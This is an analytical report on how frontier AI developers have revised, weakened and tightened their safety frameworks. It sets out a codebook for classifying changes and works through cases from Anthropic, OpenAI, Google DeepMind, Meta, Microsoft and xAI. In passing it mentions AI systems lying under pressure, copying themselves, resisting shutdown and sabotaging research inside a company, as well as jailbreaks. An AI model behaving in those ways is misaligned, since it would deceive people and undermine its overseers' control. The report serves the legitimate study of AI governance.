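# How AI developers' safety frameworks are revised, weakened and tightened

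## What safety frameworks are and how often they have been revised

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will manage the risk that its most capable models help to cause a catastrophe. The developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and states what it will do if a model has them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) define frameworks as corporate policies that outline a company's risk management and justify the claim that it keeps risk acceptable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all safety frameworks.

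Companies can revise the frameworks they write, and some have done so many times. Anyone who wants to know what a developer has promised therefore has to check which version is in force and whether it requires more or less of the developer than the previous one.

### The parts of a framework

In an invented example of how a framework's parts fit together, a developer has just trained a model called Heron. The developer's framework names three risk categories: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The problem arises in the chemical and biological weapons category.

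For each category, the framework sets a threshold, the level of capability at which the developer must do something more. Heron's developer might borrow its wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The developer can't measure this ability directly, so it needs a test. It recruits forty biology graduates, gives half of them Heron and the other half only a search engine, and asks everyone to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Experts then mark the plans without knowing who had Heron. Suppose the developer decided beforehand that Heron crosses the threshold if the group using it scores twice as high as the other group, and it does.

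The framework now requires safeguards against misuse and theft. Those against misuse by customers include, for example, classifiers, which are smaller models that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Others protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without a classifier. The developer can't release Heron until both sets of safeguards are working, and under a stricter framework it would also have to stop training more capable models. Someone also has to decide whether the threshold has been crossed and, later, whether the safeguards are good enough. For Heron, the chief executive decides, on written advice from the safety team and with a report to the board.

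Safety frameworks are built around a conditional promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues describe this in risk management terms. A "key risk indicator" is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a "key control indicator" is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. They argue that developers should commit in advance to pausing if they cannot get the safeguards to that level. Anthropic's policy long took this form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, likewise describe the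 older policy as a set of capability levels with matching safeguards and a commitment to pause.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation meant stronger safeguards before release.

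Most real frameworks are much looser than Heron's. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues grant that these standards are demanding for a young field, but they also calculated that a company adopting the best practices already found among its peers would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores. The weaknesses include the parts that Heron's framework relies on. Thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable definition, many developers write only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

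Precision also varies within a single document. Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold depends on the phrase "significantly help", which is open to judgement. Its threshold for automated AI research is much more exact. One way to meet it is if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Vague promises are harder to break than exact ones. They also make it harder to tell whether a revision requires less, because the reader must first decide what the old wording required.

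### The versions so far

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would each publish one. Twelve developers have now published frameworks, including the first three.

Seven of the twelve have issued at least one new version. The counts below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study for which Zhu collected every public version that could still be found.

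| Developer | Name of the framework when first published | First version | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 4 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | June 2024 | 2 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | 2 |
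| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 | 5 |

Developers have revised their frameworks nineteen times in all. Anthropic has made eight of these revisions, xAI four and Google DeepMind three, with Google DeepMind publishing its second version in February 2025 and its third that September. Four other companies have revised their frameworks once each, including OpenAI, whose second version dates from April 2025. The remaining five developers, including Cohere and the Emirati company G42, have published only one version each. General claims about how developers revise their frameworks therefore rest largely on Anthropic, which has made the most revisions and kept the fullest public record of them.

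Anthropic's own dates show how the pace has changed.

| Anthropic's version | In force from | Days until the next version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | none by 6 December 2026 |

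The first version lasted more than a year. Versions 3.0 to 3.3 together lasted 134 days, less than version 2.0 alone. The quick revisions then stopped, and version 3.4 has been in place for about five months.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a framework changed, because the developer picks them, and a count of versions measures only how often the developer reissued the text. Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and version 2.2 as a minor revision to one footnote. But that footnote defined which dishonest employees the company's security had to be able to stop, and the revision excluded more of them.

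The count also understates how often frameworks were revised. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with different text at the same web address, or under the same version label, without giving it a new number. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, and three versions known to have existed could not be recovered.

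Some changes never reach the framework because the relevant text is in another document. Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has kept many of its concrete plans in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a change to one of these goals, which was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company declared the goal met on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The framework stayed at version 3.4 throughout.

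### Where things stood in December 2026

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but the newest version listed there is still 3.4. Anthropic sometimes updates the page without issuing a new version of the policy. In March 2026, for instance, it posted a revised procedure for employees who want to report breaches of the policy. Anthropic's row in the first table is therefore current. The other six rows are only as recent as Zhu's collection, and any of those companies may have published a new version since.

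On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI said it had become more concerned because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify Astra.

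The later signs are less clear. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which could be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) explains OpenAI's safeguards from research through to release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by 6 December, which leaves the April 2025 version as the latest.

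### Voluntary frameworks and compliance documents

Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", which it chose to adopt and can amend. Developers generally provide for amendments in the text of their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, writes that it always meant its policy to be a "living document" and will keep updating it as it learns more about AI capabilities and risks. Each company decides for itself whether to amend its framework, though the rules on who inside the company must approve an amendment differ between developers.

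California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to keep one and supply it to regulators. Both also impose duties when a developer changes its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second document to meet these rules, rather than relying on their existing frameworks.

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document is meant to show how the company's practices align with the Californian and European rules, unlike Microsoft's earlier framework of the same name, which is voluntary. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. It covers areas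 such as incident response and reporting on models, and the risks it addresses include cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Anthropic similarly wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it uses separate documents where the law requires more or something different. In the voluntary policy, "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning, roughly a threat to human existence or to the stability of the world. Where a statute such as California's defines the term by specific thresholds, Anthropic addresses that definition in its compliance documents. A promise about "catastrophic risk" in the policy therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the same events as one in the compliance documents.

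Anyone following revisions has to track two documents, because a company can amend either one without changing the other. Anthropic's compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, had four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic provides an itemised list of the changes. However, Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts the current one, so readers can't check Anthropic's list against them.

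## What counts as a weakening

Judging whether a developer has weakened its framework requires a rule for deciding which differences between two versions matter and whether each one weakens or tightens the framework. Most assessments of frameworks lack such a rule because they score a single version at a time. Zhu needed one to count changes, and wrote a codebook, a set of instructions for classifying each passage. In the final version, dated 3 September 2026, Zhu settled six questions that came up in the first round of coding.

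### Material changes

The codebook deals with one commitment at a time. A sentence is a commitment if the developer uses it to promise an action, even conditionally, in wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Sentences that define a term, describe the dangers of AI, report a past test or set out other people's obligations are not commitments.

For each commitment in the old version, the coder finds the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, even if the developer has reworded it or moved it to another section. The coder then decides whether the change is material, meaning it alters at least one of six things. The examples below come from the imaginary developer of Heron.

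| What changes | Old text | Weaker text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | We will test for help with chemical and biological weapons. | We will test for help with biological weapons. |
| Threshold or trigger | Heron crosses the threshold if its users score twice as high as the other group. | Heron crosses the threshold if its users score four times as high. |
| Actor | Outside experts will test the safeguards. | Our staff will test the safeguards. |
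| Strength | We will repeat the tests after release. | We may repeat the tests after release. |
| Disclosure | We will publish the results. | We will give the results to our board. |
| Consequence | If the safeguards fail, we will not release Heron. | If the safeguards fail, we will release Heron to selected customers only. |

Rewording a rule without changing its strength is not material, nor is reorganising the text, correcting typos or adding examples of an unchanged rule. Magic, a developer of AI coding models, set a testing trigger at 50% on a programming benchmark and later replaced the benchmark scores it had used to explain that choice. Zhu ruled that this was not material because only the explanation had changed.

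Each commitment is coded as retained, tightened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A retained commitment has not materially changed, a relocated one survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations, and an added one has no counterpart in the old version. In the totals, Zhu groups removals and relocations with weakenings and counts additions separately. If Heron's developer drops outside testing and starts to publish a quarterly risk report, the codebook records one removal and one addition, and the addition does not offset the removal.

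People can disagree about whether moving a commitment to another document weakens it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included plans for security audits, with sample checks of the controls and independent testing by well-known experts. Version 3.0 has no such passage, but the company's Frontier Compliance Framework still provides for regular tests and independent review of its security controls. Zhu first coded this change as a removal and later as a relocation. A promise in a compliance document may be easier to enforce than one in the voluntary policy, but the passage in the compliance framework is less specific about what the audits involve.

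### The ladder of obligation

English has many ways of half-promising something, and the codebook sorts them onto a ladder with four rungs.

| Rung | Typical wording |
|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | must, will, commit to, or a statement of practice in the present tense |
| 2 | intend to, aim to, expect to |
| 3 | may, could, consider |
| 4 (weakest) | recommend, encourage |

Moving a commitment down the ladder weakens it, while changing "must" to "will" only rewords it. A developer can comply with a commitment on the third rung without doing anything.

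Present-tense sentences are harder to place. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) contains the sentence "We apply state-of-the-art safety mitigations". Read literally, this describes what the company does now and doesn't commit it to doing the same next year. Zhu puts such sentences on the top rung because policy documents normally state standing commitments in the present tense. Without that rule, much of what the frameworks contain would not count as a commitment.

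The clearest weakening in wording concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are at an acceptable level. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required a safety case for models that reached a misuse threshold. The company promised that, after release, the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" (attacking its own system to find flaws) and whenever it revised its account of the threats. In version 3.0, as Stelling and colleagues point out, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

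The new verb is two steps weaker, and the new text also adds a condition. Google might still update its safety cases as often as it would have under version 2.0. But leaving a safety case untouched after release, which would have broken a commitment under version 2.0, would not break one under version 3.0. This is arguably true even if the monitoring showed that an update was necessary, because the verb is still "may".

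### Breach, vagueness and changes of practice

A developer weakens a commitment only if it rewrites the text so that it requires less. Suppose Heron's developer has promised that outside experts will test the safeguards before each release. If it releases Heron without the test, it has broken the promise but has not weakened it. If it cuts the test from three weeks to two days without changing the text, it has changed its practice but not the commitment. If the first version of the framework had said only that outside experts "may" test the safeguards, the commitment would have been weak from the start rather than weakened by a revision.

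xAI provides an example of a breach. Stelling and colleagues report that the company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Finding a breach requires evidence of what the company did, whereas finding a weakening requires only the two texts. A developer that expects to break a promise can also amend it first, and then there is a weakening and no breach. A perfect record of compliance is therefore compatible with a framework that requires less every year.

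Vagueness is a property of a single version. The sentence "We will review the Framework periodically" appears in both versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It sets no interval in either, so it is equally vague in both, and the codebook counts it as retained. Stelling and colleagues would mark such wording down each time they scored it. The two methods measure different things, so a company could do badly on one and well on the other. For example, a developer that promised almost nothing in its first version could score badly with Stelling and colleagues but would have very little left to weaken.

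Changes in practice are the hardest to observe from outside. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the reverse. They add that companies may make some revisions because they found that the original commitment was badly calibrated. A count of weakenings therefore shows that the text requires less care, but it can't establish that a company has become less careful.

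That is still worth knowing, because outsiders can read the text but usually can't observe the practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may underrate a company with strong internal practices and little documentation, but they chose criteria they think companies should document publicly. They argue that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell such a company from one that writes detailed promises and ignores them.

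### Hard cases

In 2025 Microsoft wrote, "Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion" of how the framework might need to improve. In the next version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the same sentence begins "At least every twelve months". Both versions use "will", and Microsoft can still hold the discussion more often, but Zhu codes the change as a weakening because the company now has to hold only one discussion a year instead of two.

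Microsoft said it was aligning the interval with its regulatory obligations, and the European code of practice does require signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't affect the coding, because the codebook's baseline is the old text, not the law or good practice.

Another of Microsoft's changes is harder to classify as a weakening or a tightening. In 2025 the company promised to repeat its in-depth tests of a model's dangerous capabilities "at least once every six months". The 2026 text requires a repeat only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as giving customers the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). This could mean more frequent tests for a model that changes every month, but no repeat tests for one that never changes. The older rule had an advantage for unchanged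 models, since people sometimes find ways to get better performance from a model without changing it. Microsoft has kept a six-monthly screening with general benchmarks, which might catch some of those gains.

Under the codebook, whether deleting an item from a list drops a commitment or only an example depends on the words before the list. After "including", each item is part of the commitment, so deleting one is material. After "such as" or "for example", the items only illustrate a rule that stands without them. Lawyers usually presume that a list after "including" is incomplete, but as Zhu points out, even an incomplete list guarantees the items it names.

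Version 2.0 of Google's framework requires a set of safeguards against misuse that "includes, as appropriate," safety fine-tuning, the filtering and detection of misuse, and response protocols. In version 3.0, the safeguards "may include measures such as" six items, among them user verification and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). The list is longer, but every item on it is now only an example. Under the codebook's rule, this suggests a weakening, although "as appropriate" had already given Google some discretion. Google could also now delete bug bounties from the list in a later version without making a material change.

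A rule like this still leaves room for argument. Meta once replaced its framework file without giving it a new version number. The new file changed "i.e." to "e.g." in the definition of a "net new" risk, which turned a complete list of the ways a risk could be new into a set of examples. Zhu judged the change not material, though one could argue that it widened the definition.

Definitions are hard to code with this codebook, because a sentence that defines a term isn't a commitment. To catch a changed definition, a coder has to notice which commitments depend on it. A coder could miss a change like Anthropic's revision of the footnote in version 2.2.

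### Changes in both directions

Some revisions make a commitment looser in one respect and stricter in another. Meta's first framework gave the instruction "Do not release" for models in its high-risk category. The 2026 version changed this to "Deploy with mitigations", but it requires Meta to have strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. That requirement is more demanding than anything in the old passage. Under the old text, Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate levels, so the company may always have expected to release such models eventually.

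Under the codebook, coders record a weakening and flag it when a commitment is tightened in one respect and weakened in another. Meta's change is therefore a flagged weakening. With this rule, coders don't have to decide whether better evidence makes up for a lost prohibition, a question on which reasonable people would disagree. However, the rule modestly tilts the totals towards weakening. Leaving out the flagged cases lowers the share of weakenings among traced changes from 75% to 70%.

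The rule can also give odd results. In 2025 Microsoft promised to publish updates to its framework at the same time as it adopted them, "where appropriate". The 2026 version requires the company to publish all material revisions within 30 days. Microsoft can no longer withhold a material revision because it considers publication inappropriate, but it can now wait up to a month, and the promise no longer covers minor revisions. The codebook's rule would count this as a weakening, although many readers would prefer the new text, probably with good reason.

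### Other ways of counting

Zhu considered and rejected three other methods. The simplest is to count every edit marked in a redline, but that would treat a corrected date and a deleted safeguard as equal. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked fifteen passages. Six of the edits were editorial, and the other nine amounted to five material changes.

A second method is to compare versions by scoring each against a standard of quality, such as the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. A score measures how good a framework is at one moment, and may not show what happened to a particular promise. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave Google 50% on the criterion relevant to its sentence about safety cases that "may be updated", and called its reference to monitoring safeguards the most explicit in the industry. They found that the sentence had replaced a firmer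 commitment only when they compared it with version 2.0. Their scale moves in steps, from 25% to 50% to 75% in the middle, so a small weakening may not change the score. A commitment on a subject outside the 65 criteria could disappear without affecting the score.

The third method would count only changes on the ladder of obligation. It would catch Google's move from "will" to "may" but miss the change to Microsoft's review interval, because the verb stayed the same. According to Zhu, most of the material changes in the study were changes of scope, actor or consequence, so this method would miss them.

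Zhu's method counts every material change once, whatever its importance, which limits the usefulness of any total based on it. Moving a review meeting from every six months to every twelve counts as much as dropping a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

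## Redefined thresholds and removed risk categories

A framework's central promise is conditional, so a developer can commit itself to less by changing the condition, even if it leaves every safeguard as it was. Suppose the developer set a threshold at a doubling of scores, and people using Heron score three times as high as the group without it. Heron is over that threshold. But if the developer has since raised the threshold to a quadrupling, it can release Heron without the safeguards and still keep its promise.

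Zhu traced 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, including additions. Developers repeatedly removed numerical values. In other revisions, they narrowed the set of models or attackers that the framework covers, or stopped tracking a type of risk.

### Lost numbers

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" this way, drops the 2x example, and replaces the 2020-2024 baseline with "historical rates". Google described the new definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement.

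The table applies both versions to models that raise the pace of AI progress to 2.1 or 1.9 times its 2020–2024 level.

| Case | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Google has used the model in research, and progress runs at 2.1 times the old rate | Crossed | Probably crossed, if Google considers the increase substantial |
| Google has used the model in research, and progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate | Arguable | Arguable, with no figure for comparison |
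| Tests suggest the model could raise progress to 2.1 times the old rate, but Google has not used it in research | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Tests suggest the model could raise progress to 1.9 times the old rate, but Google has not used it in research | Arguable | Not crossed |

The figure was an example, introduced by "e.g.", rather than a strict cut-off. But under version 2.0, Google would have had to explain why a 1.9-fold increase wasn't substantial when a doubling was, which it no longer has to do.

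The new baseline could make the threshold easier or harder to cross, depending on which years Google includes. Suppose progress in 2025 was already 1.5 times as fast as in 2020–2024. If a model then raises the rate to 2.1 times the 2020–2024 level, progress is only 40% faster than in 2025, so the model's effect looks smaller if the baseline includes 2025. The effect looks larger if the baseline includes a slower period before 2020.

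Deleting "can" is the clearest weakening. Under version 2.0, test results could put a model over the threshold before anyone had used it, whereas under version 3.0 the acceleration has to happen first. Waiting has some merit because forecasts of how much a model will speed up research are unreliable, but safeguards are most useful before the model is in use. Zhu codes the change as a weakening because of the lost number. Under the codebook's rule, however, an example after "e.g." doesn't define the commitment, so the deletion of "can" is a better reason for the same verdict.

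xAI gave up two numbers that were strict cut-offs. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The model also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) instead applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with "a margin of security". The company considers the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards, and then makes an overall judgement. The passage on accepting risk contains no figures.

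Under the December text, a model that lied in 45% of the MASK tests would have passed and one that lied in 55% would have failed. Since June, people outside xAI can't tell whether these or any other models would pass. The MASK limit was so lax that its loss may matter little, and xAI could be applying a stricter one in private. The biology limit was more demanding, so its loss matters more. But the new criteria apply to development as well as release, and they extend to cyberattacks, for which the old framework had no numerical limit.

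Some developers have also removed numerical thresholds from their rules on when to test models. Naver's 2024 framework aimed for quarterly evaluations, with an earlier one if a model's performance had increased sixfold. The 2026 version replaces this with an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, or after six months' worth of other improvements. Since version 3.0, the company has instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. Version 3.4 (2026) also requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already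 analysed. This requirement depends on Anthropic's judgement rather than a fixed threshold, and if the company decides that the increase is not significant, the analysis can wait for the next report.

### Narrower scope

By 28 March 2025, Meta had changed the text of its framework without changing the version label. The framework had covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the frontier, and Meta deleted the words "match or". Zhu reads the edit as excluding models that only match those capabilities.

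This exempts a company that is level with or slightly behind its rivals. If Meta trained a model exactly as good as the best existing one at planning a chemical attack, the old text would have covered it, but the new text wouldn't. The rival's model may have safeguards that block help with such an attack, and the framework wouldn't require Meta to match them, because Meta's model would fall outside it. This weakens one possible defense of the change, that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

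The same replacement changed the trigger for refusing to release a model from help towards "a catastrophic outcome" to help towards "a threat scenario". Zhu judged this change to be material as well, though the phrases alone don't show which trigger is wider.

Footnote 6 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that OpenAI makes from its other models, for example by fine-tuning them, distilling them (training a smaller model to imitate the original) or quantizing them (storing their weights with less precision). If the original model didn't cross the High threshold, above which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, the derived model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. Zhu counts the footnote as a weakening of the 2023 text.

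For most derived models this is reasonable. A quantized model is rarely more capable than the original, and OpenAI tries to measure everything that a determined attacker could get out of the original. The problem arises when the original is just under the threshold. Suppose High corresponds to 60 points on a biology test, the original scores 58, and fine-tuning on laboratory procedures adds three points. The new model scores 61, which is above the threshold, even though three points may not be a significant increase.

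Another passage might still cover the model, because it applies the framework to any updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The footnote and that passage support different conclusions about whether the framework covers such a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard is the protection against theft that the company requires for models above certain thresholds. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

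Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework excludes two kinds of insider from the threats its security measures must address. One is a brilliant engineer who decides to steal a model alone, and the other is a junior employee of ordinary skill whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. The earlier text didn't explicitly exclude either, so this loosens the framework. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for the change. The company's main concern about biological weapons was that large numbers of people would gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, was a likelier cause of this than theft, and that too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much. In automated research, its concern was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

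The argument about biological weapons has a gap, because a single thief who posts the weights online also gives large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic's point about numbers therefore depends on how likely each employee who could steal the weights is to try, which Anthropic doesn't discuss in the changelog.

### Fewer levels and categories

OpenAI's first framework rated risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The April 2025 version keeps only High and Critical. According to OpenAI, the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. If they triggered no safeguards, removing them did not reduce protection, but outsiders lost a rough indication of how close a model was to High. A move from Low to Medium used to serve as a warning. Now a model far below High and one just under it get the same description, and footnote 6 does not distinguish between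 them either.

The same revision cut the categories that OpenAI tracks to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for tracked capabilities at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards against them. Self-improvement came out of an older category called model autonomy. OpenAI moved the rest of that category, including a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown, to a new list of Research Categories. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the same list.

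OpenAI promises to study its Research Categories but sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. For nuclear weapons, it explains that building one takes classified expertise and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI doesn't deny that the harm would be severe. The problem seems to be that the risk is hard to measure, which doesn't show that it is small.

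Anthropic had relaxed its threshold for the same ability to replicate six months earlier, in version 2.0 of its policy, released in late 2024. Under the first version, from 2023, a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously automatically needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its preparations. The company said it had originally wanted a threshold in place while it studied the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. If that is right, the first version was too strict, but the change still weakened the policy because such a model no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.

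In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped a promise about risks it had not yet assessed. Version 2.2 had committed it to "maintain a list of capabilities" that needed significant investigation and might require stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 had included cyber operations among such capabilities, as *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted at the time. Version 3.0 has no list, and none of its four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. That omission has mattered more since September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

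Risk Reports partly replace the list that Anthropic gave up. Under version 3.4, each report has to explain how Anthropic chose the risks it assesses, so readers can judge the choice. But Anthropic doesn't have to name the dangers it is still investigating. OpenAI's Research Categories are much closer to the old list.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework entirely, without making it a Research Category. The main reason it gives is that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria for a tracked risk, of which the April 2025 version sets five:

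- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People couldn't cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with tools from before frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

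OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. The last is the most likely, because manipulation tends to work slowly and people can respond to it along the way. The definition of severe harm is also hard to meet, since few plausible influence campaigns would kill thousands of people.

OpenAI also says it deals with persuasion by other means. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby, and it investigates influence operations that use them. It continues to study how persuasive its models are, including their effects on users' emotional well-being. It thinks many of the remaining problems need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and laws that help people see where content came from.

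The obvious objection is that these measures don't replace the requirements for a tracked category. For a tracked category, OpenAI has to test a model before release, and hold it back if the model reaches High and the safeguards are inadequate. A ban on political use doesn't stop a release, and investigators find an influence operation only after it has started. Under the April 2025 framework, no degree of persuasive ability is enough on its own to delay a model.

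Critics can also object to the criteria themselves. OpenAI introduced them and used them to exclude persuasion in the same revision. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable rules out much of what people fear from persuasive AI, which is a gradual change in what millions of people believe. Yet some political harms might meet the requirement, because a country can't easily rerun an election after finding out that an AI campaign changed the result.

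There are good reasons for OpenAI to deal with persuasion separately, but they don't explain why it should have no release threshold at all. A framework needs a boundary, and one built around mass casualties may lose its focus if it takes on harms of a different kind. Monitoring real influence operations may also reveal more about a slow, social harm than a laboratory test would. Yet when OpenAI's compliance document addressed harmful manipulation in May 2026, the company's Preparedness Framework had no threshold for it to use.

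### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.1 (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a team with expert support and moderate resources, to make weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current version, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. With its help, a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists must be able to take a weapon from design to use. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

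Anthropic thus tightened the threshold by lowering the harm required, but loosened it by requiring more help from the model. A model that gives a strong team useful advice but can't replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold, and doesn't cross the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, crosses only the new one. Under the codebook, the change would count as a flagged weakening. Another advantage of the new text is its fixed comparison with the best AI available in 2023. Without that, a new model would cross the threshold only if it improved on the help people could already get from the last one.

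Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. This threshold matters more than most because it also defines the "highly capable" models covered by Anthropic's promises about competitors and by some of its promises of outside review.

From version 2.1 until February 2026, this threshold had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It added that ruling out the lower level was becoming difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

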